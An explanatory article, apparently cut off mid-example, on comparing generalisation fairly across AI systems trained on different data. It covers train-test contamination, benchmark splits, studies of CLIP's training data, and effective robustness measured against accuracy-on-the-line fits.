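# Measuring generalisation fairly across AI systems trained on very different data and compute

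## What does it mean to compare how well two AI systems generalise?

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's performance beyond the examples it learned from. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on language-processing systems, defines it roughly as the ability to carry knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience. For decades, giving two systems the same test and comparing their scores was nearly enough to compare this ability. That changed when developers began to train on much of the public web, each on a different and usually secret selection of it.

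A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, has billions of them. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model does well on a set of examples, the training data. Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more specific collection, such as worked medical questions. The released system is the model that customers use. A benchmark is a shared set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets people rank many systems on one scale.

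### The held-out split

The classical way to test generalisation is to keep some data out of training. A researcher might shuffle 10,000 labelled photographs, train a model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000, which form the held-out split. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt reduces the benchmark tradition to this method, in which model builders may do what they like with the training set and models are ranked by their results on the test set.

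Shuffling matters because of an assumption about where data come from. Statisticians treat each example, an input X with its correct answer Y, as a draw from a probability distribution. We write P_tr(X, Y) for the training distribution and P_te(X, Y) for the test distribution. In the classical setting, P_tr = P_te and the draws are independent, a condition called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). If future examples also come from that distribution, the average error on the held-out split is an unbiased estimate of the error to expect on them, as *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) explains. Chance may make the estimate too high or too low, but it is right on average. When P_tr and P_te differ, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem out-of-distribution.

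Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting competition at NIST, the US standards agency, where the condition failed. Census workers had written the training samples, and high-school students had written the official test samples. Systems with under 1% error on held-out census handwriting did substantially worse on the students' handwriting. Yann LeCun later re-divided the data so that the training and test sets each included both groups but shared no writers. The new dataset, MNIST, was the field's standard beginner's dataset for years.

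The old arrangement also made comparisons fair, almost by accident. As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, whoever designed a test generally specified the training set too. Entrants learned from the same examples, so a higher score could fairly count in favour of the method. Now developers choose the training data and often keep them private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. A question posted online this year can end up in next year's training data, and even a newly written question may rely on a Wikipedia article that only one of the systems trained on. Outsiders can't solve this by randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, because they don't have the full dataset.

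Web text also changes over time. Thomas and colleagues trained separate models of 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from every year. Because text from some years is harder to predict, they subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year. The remaining error grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text. Every system in use is in that position, because its training data comes from before the time it is used.

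### Two systems with the same score

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B both score 80 on the same 100-question test. A's training data included near-copies of 50 of the questions, and A gets 48 of those right and 32 of the other 50. B's training data included none of the 100 questions, and B gets 40 right in each half. On the 50 questions new to both systems, A scores 64% and B scores 80%.

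Someone who sees only the totals will call the two equal, and more careful marking would not expose the mistake. To split A's score one has to know which questions A had effectively met before. (Fifty questions is also a small sample. If the two systems err independently, a gap of 16 points carries a standard error of about 9, so the percentages here are best taken as true rates and not as estimates.)

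OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and said that there was no contamination, meaning no test items in the training data. Zhang and colleagues recount that users later found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. The recent problems may have been harder, but they would have to be much harder to explain a drop from a perfect score to zero.

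### Five things a comparison can mean

B does better than A on new questions of this sort, but people who compare systems often want to know something else, and which system comes out ahead can depend on what they want to know. Suppose A's developer used ten times as much computing power as B's, mostly on general text with little about the tested subject apart from those near-copies. B's developer used a smaller collection that included many textbooks on the subject. Both systems and the results below are invented.

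| Question | What the tester does | Result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which released system does better on unseen work? | Tests both as shipped, on new questions | A 64%, B 80% | B |
| Which does better than its training data would predict? | Compares each score with the usual score of systems with a similar training record | A 64% where 55% is usual; B 80% where 85% is usual | A |
| Which would do better after equal preparation? | Trains both further on the same practice set, then tests them | A 86%, B 83% | A |
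| Which learning procedure is better for equal data and compute? | Trains a new model by each procedure on the same data with the same computing power | A's procedure 70%, B's 75% | B |
| Which learns new tasks from least experience? | Teaches both an unfamiliar task and counts the examples each needs | A 20 examples, B 60 | A, if earlier training is free |

A hospital choosing software needs only the top row, because it will use the system as shipped, even if B's lead comes from training on well-chosen textbooks. A researcher who wants to know whether some design makes systems more robust than their data alone would make them needs to compare each system's accuracy with what was expected. The usual measure of this difference is effective robustness, which is a system's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on familiar data. High effective robustness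 doesn't make a system the better choice for a buyer. A is still the worse product, although its accuracy is 9 points higher than predicted.

The case for equal preparation rests on an analogy in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A weaker student who crammed for an exam can outscore a stronger one who did not, so anyone trying to identify the stronger student has to adjust for the cramming. Testers can make a similar adjustment for models by fine-tuning each one on the same task-specific data before the test, a method known as train-before-test. In the example, A gains 22 points from the practice set and B only 3, because B had already learned most of that material from its textbooks. The result measures how well each model could perform if someone trained it further.

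A's narrow lead in that row may come entirely from the tenfold difference in computing power at the start, which equal preparation at the end does not cancel. A laboratory choosing a recipe for its next model therefore cares about how the two learning procedures compare under equal conditions, where B's comes out ahead. This comparison is the cleanest but usually the hardest to carry out, because it requires training from scratch and knowing both recipes.

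Which system does better in the bottom row depends on whether earlier training is counted. A needs a third as many examples as B to learn the new task, but it has already had far more training. Skill-acquisition efficiency, the gain in skill for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, also counts that earlier training, and by this measure B might be the more efficient learner.

Whichever question one picks, the tester must specify what the unseen work is like. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that the way a tester divides training from test data determines which form of generalisation the score reflects. A split by date, for instance, measures something different from a random split. The tester cannot ask for generalisation to everything because, as Yu and colleagues observe, no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and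 even the manageable kinds of difference are hard to handle all at once.

Doing well on one kind of unfamiliar data may not predict doing well on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two open families, OLMo2 and OPT, and tested them on several out-of-distribution sets during training. They then removed the part of each score explained by performance on familiar data and checked whether the remainders were correlated. Some pairs of test sets were positively correlated and others negatively, and which pairs did which depended strongly on the model. The claim that one system generalises better than another is therefore at best shorthand for a claim about a particular kind of unfamiliar data.

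### One model, or the way of making it

Hupkes and colleagues drew up a taxonomy that classifies generalisation experiments on five axes, and applied it to 619 experiments in 449 papers. The first axis is the experiment's motivation, which may be practical, cognitive (does the model generalise as people do?), intrinsic (did it learn the task as intended?) or related to fairness. The second is the type of generalisation, which may be to new combinations of familiar parts, new grammatical structures, new tasks, new languages or new subject domains, or may be robustness more broadly. The other three are the kind of difference between the datasets, its source, and its locus (the stages of training and testing between which it occurs).

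Two collections of data can differ in which inputs appear, p(x), and in which answer is right for a given input, p(y|x). Together these give the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes. In a label shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. The difference may occur naturally, or a researcher may create it by dividing one collection, by writing artificial data for one side, or by generating both collections.

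The locus matters most for A and B. Hupkes and colleagues write the life of a model as a chain of probabilities, here lightly simplified:

- Pretraining: p(θ̂ | pretraining data, settings, starting parameters)
- Training or fine-tuning: p(θ* | training data, settings, θ̂)
- Testing: p(answers | questions, θ*)

Evaluating a model instance means examining the answers of one trained model with its final parameters fixed, regardless of how it was trained. Many researchers did this with a language model that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018, testing how it handled various grammatical constructions. Evaluating a procedure means finding out whether a way of training tends to produce models that generalise well, for example whether one architecture beats another or how much extra data helps. Researchers still have to test instances, but only as samples of what the procedure produces.

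A and B, as released, are two instances, and their scores of 64% and 80% describe two particular sets of parameters. These scores alone don't show that B's architecture generalises better, because the difference could also come from the data, the computing power, the settings or chance variation in a single training run. Of the questions in the table, only the equal-data-and-compute question concerns the whole training procedure. The equal-preparation question falls between comparing instances and comparing procedures, because it takes the pretrained parameters as given and varies only what is done after pretraining.

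The taxonomy also includes the assumed shift, the term Hupkes and colleagues use when researchers say they are testing generalisation but never check how the test data relate to the training data. Sometimes they cannot check. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, contains several meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models tested on it were not public. The share of assumed shifts rose over the years the review covers. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the use of huge and often closed training datasets, and they call the rise a move in the wrong direction.

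### What outsiders do not know

Companies now disclose less about their AI systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Eight disclosed none of the basic properties of their training data, such as its size or its mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. None of the companies adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests they quoted scores on.

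The missing information is what these comparisons need. We can't tell what score to expect from a system without knowing what is in its training data, or match two systems on compute without knowing how much each used. When the test is public, unknown overlap with the training data casts doubt even on the top row of the table. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably took the most to train. Wan and colleagues suggest copyright lawsuits and commercial rivalry as reasons for withholding information, but IBM earned every available point on data and compute, so companies evidently have a choice.

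Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with enforcement starting a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported a much higher count, though the researchers had found some of the documents only by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models without a discoverable summary.

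Even a complete summary is coarse. Providers state the amount of text, images or video only within broad ranges, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* cites trade secrets as a reason for limiting detail. For scraped material, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A reader might learn from this list that A's developer had scraped a site full of exam questions, but not whether the fifty near-copies were among the pages it kept.

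## When is a test really outside a system's training distribution?

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set, so the same test can be new to one system and familiar to another. Image recognition is the clearest example because many of the datasets are public. For years researchers trained most image models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and designed OOD tests with that collection in mind. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, contains sketches of the same kinds of object. OpenAI then released CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions and did far better on such tests than models trained on ImageNet.

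The web is full of sketches, so a sketch test may not be out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, counted how many test images had a near-duplicate in each training set. LAION-400M, an open web collection used to train versions of CLIP, held near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet held near-duplicates of 0.04%. For ImageNet's own held-out photographs, which are meant to be in-distribution, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet. A leaderboard that lists models trained on ImageNet and models trained on LAION-400M in one "OOD accuracy" column is comparing performance on an unfamiliar style with performance on a familiar one.

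### What can change between training and test

Training a system on photographs of dogs and testing it on sketches of dogs introduces a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct label is still "dog".

In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before (q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y)). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms become stronger evidence of a disease. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of people with the disease cough, as do 10% of people without it. If 2% of patients have the disease, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. If 20% have it, the probability is about 67%. A diagnostic model trained before the outbreak will therefore underestimate the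 risk.

When the right answer for the same input changes, Hupkes and colleagues call it a label shift, but statisticians usually call it concept shift, as in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). The medical survey gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors once labelled bacterial pneumonia but, after 2020, might label COVID-19 pneumonia.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and answers, makes fair comparison difficult. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, and that a learner needs information about the change, for example from new labelled examples. If one system passes a test involving concept shift and another fails, the first may simply have trained on more recent data.

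### Splits by source: DomainBed and WILDS

A common way to create an OOD test is to divide data by source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) standardised this procedure in a test suite called DomainBed, which has seven image datasets, each with several domains. PACS, for example, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The tester trains a model on three of these domains, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each domain has been held out once. Because the task stays the same, the split isolates the effect of an unfamiliar source.

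Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight methods designed for out-of-distribution generalisation with plain training, which just minimises the average error on the training examples. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same tuning effort. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best of the eight methods averaged 67.2%. Their plain training also beat the previously published results for the specialised methods, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from weak baselines.

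They also had doubts about the datasets, because anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would just collect some. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. A tumour detector trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another, and a code-completion model is tested on new software repositories. Some of the datasets test subpopulation shift, in which every group in the test data also appears in training, though perhaps rarely. The score on these is the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst.

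On data from new sources, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% for the tumour detector and from 75.4% to 67.9% for code completion. Such drops don't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause, because the new source may simply be harder. In WILDS's wheat-detection task, the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America, and wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow densely. Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same test fields. The model trained on the official training set scored 49.6%, and one whose training also included some test-region images scored 63.3%. Harder fields can't explain the 13.7-point gap, since both models were tested on the same ones. The tumour comparison lacks this control, so part of its 23-point gap may reflect harder slides. Koh and colleagues also selected datasets with large drops and left out those whose real-world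 shifts made little difference, so WILDS doesn't show how much a typical change of source lowers accuracy.

### What the starting model brings

For all DomainBed tasks except the two based on MNIST digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet. The held-out domain was therefore excluded only from fine-tuning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that anyone who uses a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining dataset into the experiment.

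The choice of pretrained model matters much more than the choice of training method. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models on four DomainBed datasets and one from WILDS. On a held-out domain of OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, DomainBed's usual network scored 62.7% with plain training and 64.7% with the best specialised method. A larger model pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet scored 87.4% with plain training. The two models also differ in size and design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data. But if two teams test their methods on different starting models, they are mostly comparing the starting models. Naganuma and colleagues kept models trained on LAION out of their main experiments because its billions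 of images might include the test images.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided DomainBed's test images by how well a version of CLIP matched each one with its correct label before any fine-tuning. The best single method scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. But the poorly matched images also seem to be harder, often because the object is small or appears with other things. Even a model fine-tuned on the test domain scored 91.0% on the well-matched images and 75.8% on the poorly matched ones, so about half of the best method's 28-point drop may be because the images are harder.

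As one remedy, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled images or training from scratch. Training from scratch is stricter, but the resulting model may be quite unlike the ones people use.

### Two experiments on CLIP's training data

Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan tested whether CLIP did well on sketches because it had trained on sketches. Both deleted parts of LAION and retrained CLIP from scratch, but they reached different conclusions.

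In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked at training images that were unusually close to the test images. They began with a de-duplicated set of 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet to it. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. The remaining training data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

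The pruning removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the usual pattern for models trained on ImageNet, one with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. Images very similar to the test images thus accounted for about 5 points of a 36-point lead. The team concluded that high similarity could not be the main explanation, and credited the scale and diversity of the data.

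But the pruning left a sketch of a cat in the training data as long as it wasn't too close to any test sketch. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this domain contamination, meaning that the training data include the test's style even if they include no copies of its images. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the most thoroughly pruned 2023 dataset were still renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, cartoons and similar images.

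This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, as natural if the image kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural really were natural. Filtering with these classifiers left 57 million images, nearly all photographs, on which they trained a new CLIP. They also removed images of the wrong style from the tests. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for three training sets of equal size.

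| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| About 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but no less accurate on natural images. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues now concluded that CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came largely from training on those styles.

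The two studies' measurements are compatible. CLIP doesn't need close relatives of the test sketches in its training data, but it depends heavily on having some kind of sketch there. Without sketches it still generalises a little, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of possible answers. The classifier's 2% error rate could have left about a million images of other kinds in the training set, so the score for an unseen style may be lower. For comparing systems, the second experiment is closer to what people usually mean by OOD than the first, which answers a narrower question about near-copies.

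### Splits by combination, length, language and rarity

The 2023 study left open whether CLIP could work out what a sketched dog looks like from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. A split by combination tests this ability by withholding some pairings of familiar parts from training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) generated training text by placing facts in templates, and held out some fact-template pairs for the test. It scored separately whether the model put the fact in the right position, recalled it correctly and kept to the template's statistics. Because the model had seen each part in training, a failure suggests that it has trouble combining them. This inference doesn't hold for a web-trained model, because nobody can be sure that a pairing never occurred in pretraining.

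*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates degrees of novelty with strings of letters. If a model has learned to transform APPL, then APPL is an in-distribution test, PALP is a new arrangement of the same letters, and APPY includes a letter missing from the training inputs. These distinctions hold for a small model trained only on such strings, but the training data of a model pretrained on the web contains every letter in many arrangements.

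Another design trains on short problems and tests on longer ones to see whether the model has learned a procedure it can keep repeating. The letter-string experiments treat text length and the number of reasoning steps separately, since a long question may need only one step. A lower score on longer problems doesn't show that the procedure failed to generalise. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 90% of five-step problems without error but only 36% of fifty-step problems. The longer problems also may not be outside the training distribution if pretraining included long worked solutions.

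In a split by language, evaluators might train a model on questions in English and test it on the same kind of questions in Swahili, to separate the skill from the language it was learned in. But training data from the web contains many languages, and some pages exist in several translations. If one developer collected more Swahili than another, the test partly measures that difference.

Testers can also use concepts that are rare in the training data. This shows how much performance depends on repeated exposure, and the dependence can be strong. Teterwak and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy without fine-tuning correlated with how often a concept appeared in pretraining. But a concept that is rare in one developer's data may be common in another's, so a single list of "rare" questions isn't equally hard for every system.

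None of these splits can replace the others. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. On some pairs, networks with nearly the same accuracy on the familiar data differed widely on the unfamiliar data. On other pairs, every network failed on the unfamiliar data, however well it did on the familiar data.

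### Measuring the distance

Instead of sorting tests into familiar and unfamiliar, researchers can estimate how far each test item is from the training data. The CLIP studies used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes for each image or text so that similar items get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity of a test item t to a training set D is that of its nearest neighbour:

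s(t, D) = max over x in D of s(t, x)

In the 2023 study, CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbour in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those whose nearest neighbour was almost identical. Measuring this similarity requires an embedding model and access to the whole training set.

Counting how often a question's words or concepts occur in the training text takes less compute, but it also requires the text or a searchable index of it. Counts of exact phrases can miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that contain the same solution in different words.

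A third option, which requires only a representative sample of the training data, is to train a reference model on that sample and see what probability it gives the test item. A low probability can mean that the item is unfamiliar or just hard to predict, like a list of phone numbers. Thomas and colleagues had to correct for this when they compared web text from different years. A related method is to train a classifier to tell two collections apart and use it to estimate how much more likely an item is under one than under the other. In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues used such a classifier to pick out renditions.

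All these measures compare only inputs, so they miss a concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a way to include it. The method pairs inputs from the two datasets by optimal transport, which roughly means matching them so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, and then compares the labels within each pair. It requires labelled examples from both datasets. If a developer publishes no training data, outsiders can only measure the distance to some public web collection and hope that the training data is similar.

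A model's measure of distance may also differ from a person's. People easily recognise a dog from its outline, while image models often rely on texture, so a sketch can be much further from a photograph for a model than for a person. Teterwak and colleagues found that cars in front of historic buildings were often among the images that CLIP matched poorly with their labels, though the background would make little difference to a person. They also found that, after fine-tuning, similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly, while the match between an image and its label predicted it well. A model can evidently train on a similar picture without learning what it shows.

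In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their measure by recomputing similarities with a larger CLIP model. Across six tests, the rank correlations between the two sets of similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. This suggests that the choice of model size matters little, but the check would not reveal errors that CLIP models share.

### Defining OOD for language models

It is hard to say what a large language model's distribution covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule. Two exams may have identical questions, but if only one deducts marks for wrong answers, a system that is unsure should leave a blank on that exam and guess on the other. A model trained on similar questions under one scoring rule can therefore be outside its distribution under the other, and a search for overlapping text would not reveal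 this.

*OODBench* (2026) argues that when a model that handles both images and text is trained on data from the open web, the tester can't verify that a whole category is absent from that data. Picking an unusual category therefore no longer guarantees an out-of-distribution test.

Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they fully control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain practically no typos, and then tested it on stories with typos in a chosen share of the words. The model read one character at a time, so that a typo would not also change how the software split the text into pieces. This test really is outside the training distribution, and it is clear in what respect. However, the results describe a small model and a learning procedure, and provide little direct evidence about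 any released system.

In a controlled setting, researchers can measure a test's distance from the training distribution in exact units. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies models that receive worked examples of a linear function in the prompt and predict the next answer. Each function corresponds to a direction in space. Pretraining covered only directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis (180° would cover them all), and the tests measured error in bands of 5°. Once the pretraining angle reached about 120°, the models did well in every direction, including those left out of pretraining.

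*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar effect of variety. During training, particular tokens (the units of text a model reads) always appeared in particular roles, and the test reversed these pairings. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded. So even when two systems are equally far from a test, the one trained on more varied data can be better prepared for it.

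## How can we subtract what a system's training data would predict?

When one system's training data are closer to a test than another's, researchers can estimate each system's expected score and subtract it from the actual score. In the invented comparison of systems A and B, these estimates were simply given. A scored 64%, while systems with a similar training record usually score 55%. To get a figure like that 55%, researchers plot many models' accuracy on an in-distribution (ID) test against their accuracy on an OOD test and look for a pattern. Researchers found a very regular pattern when they tried to build the same test twice.

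### Rebuilding two test sets

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and might have been fitting their models to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For ImageNet they collected Flickr photographs from a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each class, following the original instructions closely. The new sets are ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 images, and CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000.

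Accuracy fell for every model. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model from 98.4% to 95.5%. The rankings hardly changed, though, and a simple formula came close to giving each model's accuracy on the new ImageNet set:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each point gained on the old test came with about 1.69 points on the new one, on average. The most recent models lost the least accuracy on the new test, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had mostly taught models the quirks of the old test images. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that such tuning had lowered every model's accuracy on the new test by about the same amount.

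The researchers who built ImageNet-V2 suspected that its images were slightly harder than the original test images. They knew what share of workers had selected each candidate photograph for its class. On average, 73% of workers had selected each ImageNet-V2 image, close to the 71% for the original test images. They built another set from the most popular photographs in the same pool, which averaged 93%. Models scored 2.1 points higher on that set than on the original test, and 11.8 points lower on ImageNet-V2. Both sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, so changing the selection rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, roughly the range between the best and worst of the more modern networks tested. The size of a model's drop therefore reveals little on its own, but a tester can compare it with other models' drops on the same pair of tests.

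### Why the points fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

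Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy (the probit scale) gives a linear function of s. This is true for both tests, so on this scale a classifier's accuracy on one test is a linear function of its accuracy on the other. All the classifiers fall on the same line, which is lower when the test is harder.

This explanation helps in reading the plots, though Recht and colleagues don't present it as the true one. When models fall on a line, one number per model is enough to predict both scores. For a model off the line, the difference in difficulty between the two tests is not the same as for the others, as we would expect if it had trained on different data.

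Many researchers use the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which behaves almost identically. Its inverse is called expit. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern is, using more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in later years than the training photographs. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer, or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

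They also proved a result for a simplified case. Two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres, and the test distribution rescales the clouds and shifts their centres in a random direction. If a linear classifier is independent of that direction, its OOD accuracy follows a line on the probit scale, and the fit is nearly exact when the data have many dimensions. A model pretrained on data from elsewhere could lie above the line if that data contained information about the direction.

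### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already turned the line into a measure. They imagine one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it had a large head start. They therefore fit a line to ordinary models and use it to predict each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy x:

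expected OOD accuracy = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The slope w and intercept b come from the fit. Effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus this expected value.

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust. On tests of unmodified photographs, most of those techniques gave little or no improvement. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its gains were small on test sets collected in a different way. A network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

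A model can also score well on this measure by doing badly on the ID test. Some networks, trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of whether answers hold up across neighbouring video frames. But among networks of one standard design, this training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the plain change in OOD accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

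CLIP then appeared to be an exception, scoring far above the line for ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the training data. It also notes that training on a random sample of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so the size of the training set alone would not explain the gain.

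### Two ID tests, two winners

All these results measured ID accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried a different ID test in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. With held-out YFCC images as the ID test, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' line.

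The same models can look more or less robust depending on which in-distribution (ID) test is used. A model does relatively badly on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the line relating ID scores to out-of-distribution (OOD) scores predicts a low OOD score for it. Its actual OOD score is then higher than predicted. As a result, the group of models whose training data matches the ID test less well tends to look more robust.

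Their remedy is to use one ID test for each training source and fit a plane instead of a line. With accuracy x on the first test and y on the second,

expected OOD accuracy = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the expected one.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the line for ImageNet-trained models is logit(OOD) = logit(x) − 0.6. A web-trained model scores x = 0.60 on the ImageNet test, y = 0.75 on held-out images from its own web collection, and 0.55 on the OOD test. The line predicts an OOD score of expit(0.405 − 0.6) = 0.452, so the model seems to beat that prediction by 9.8 points.

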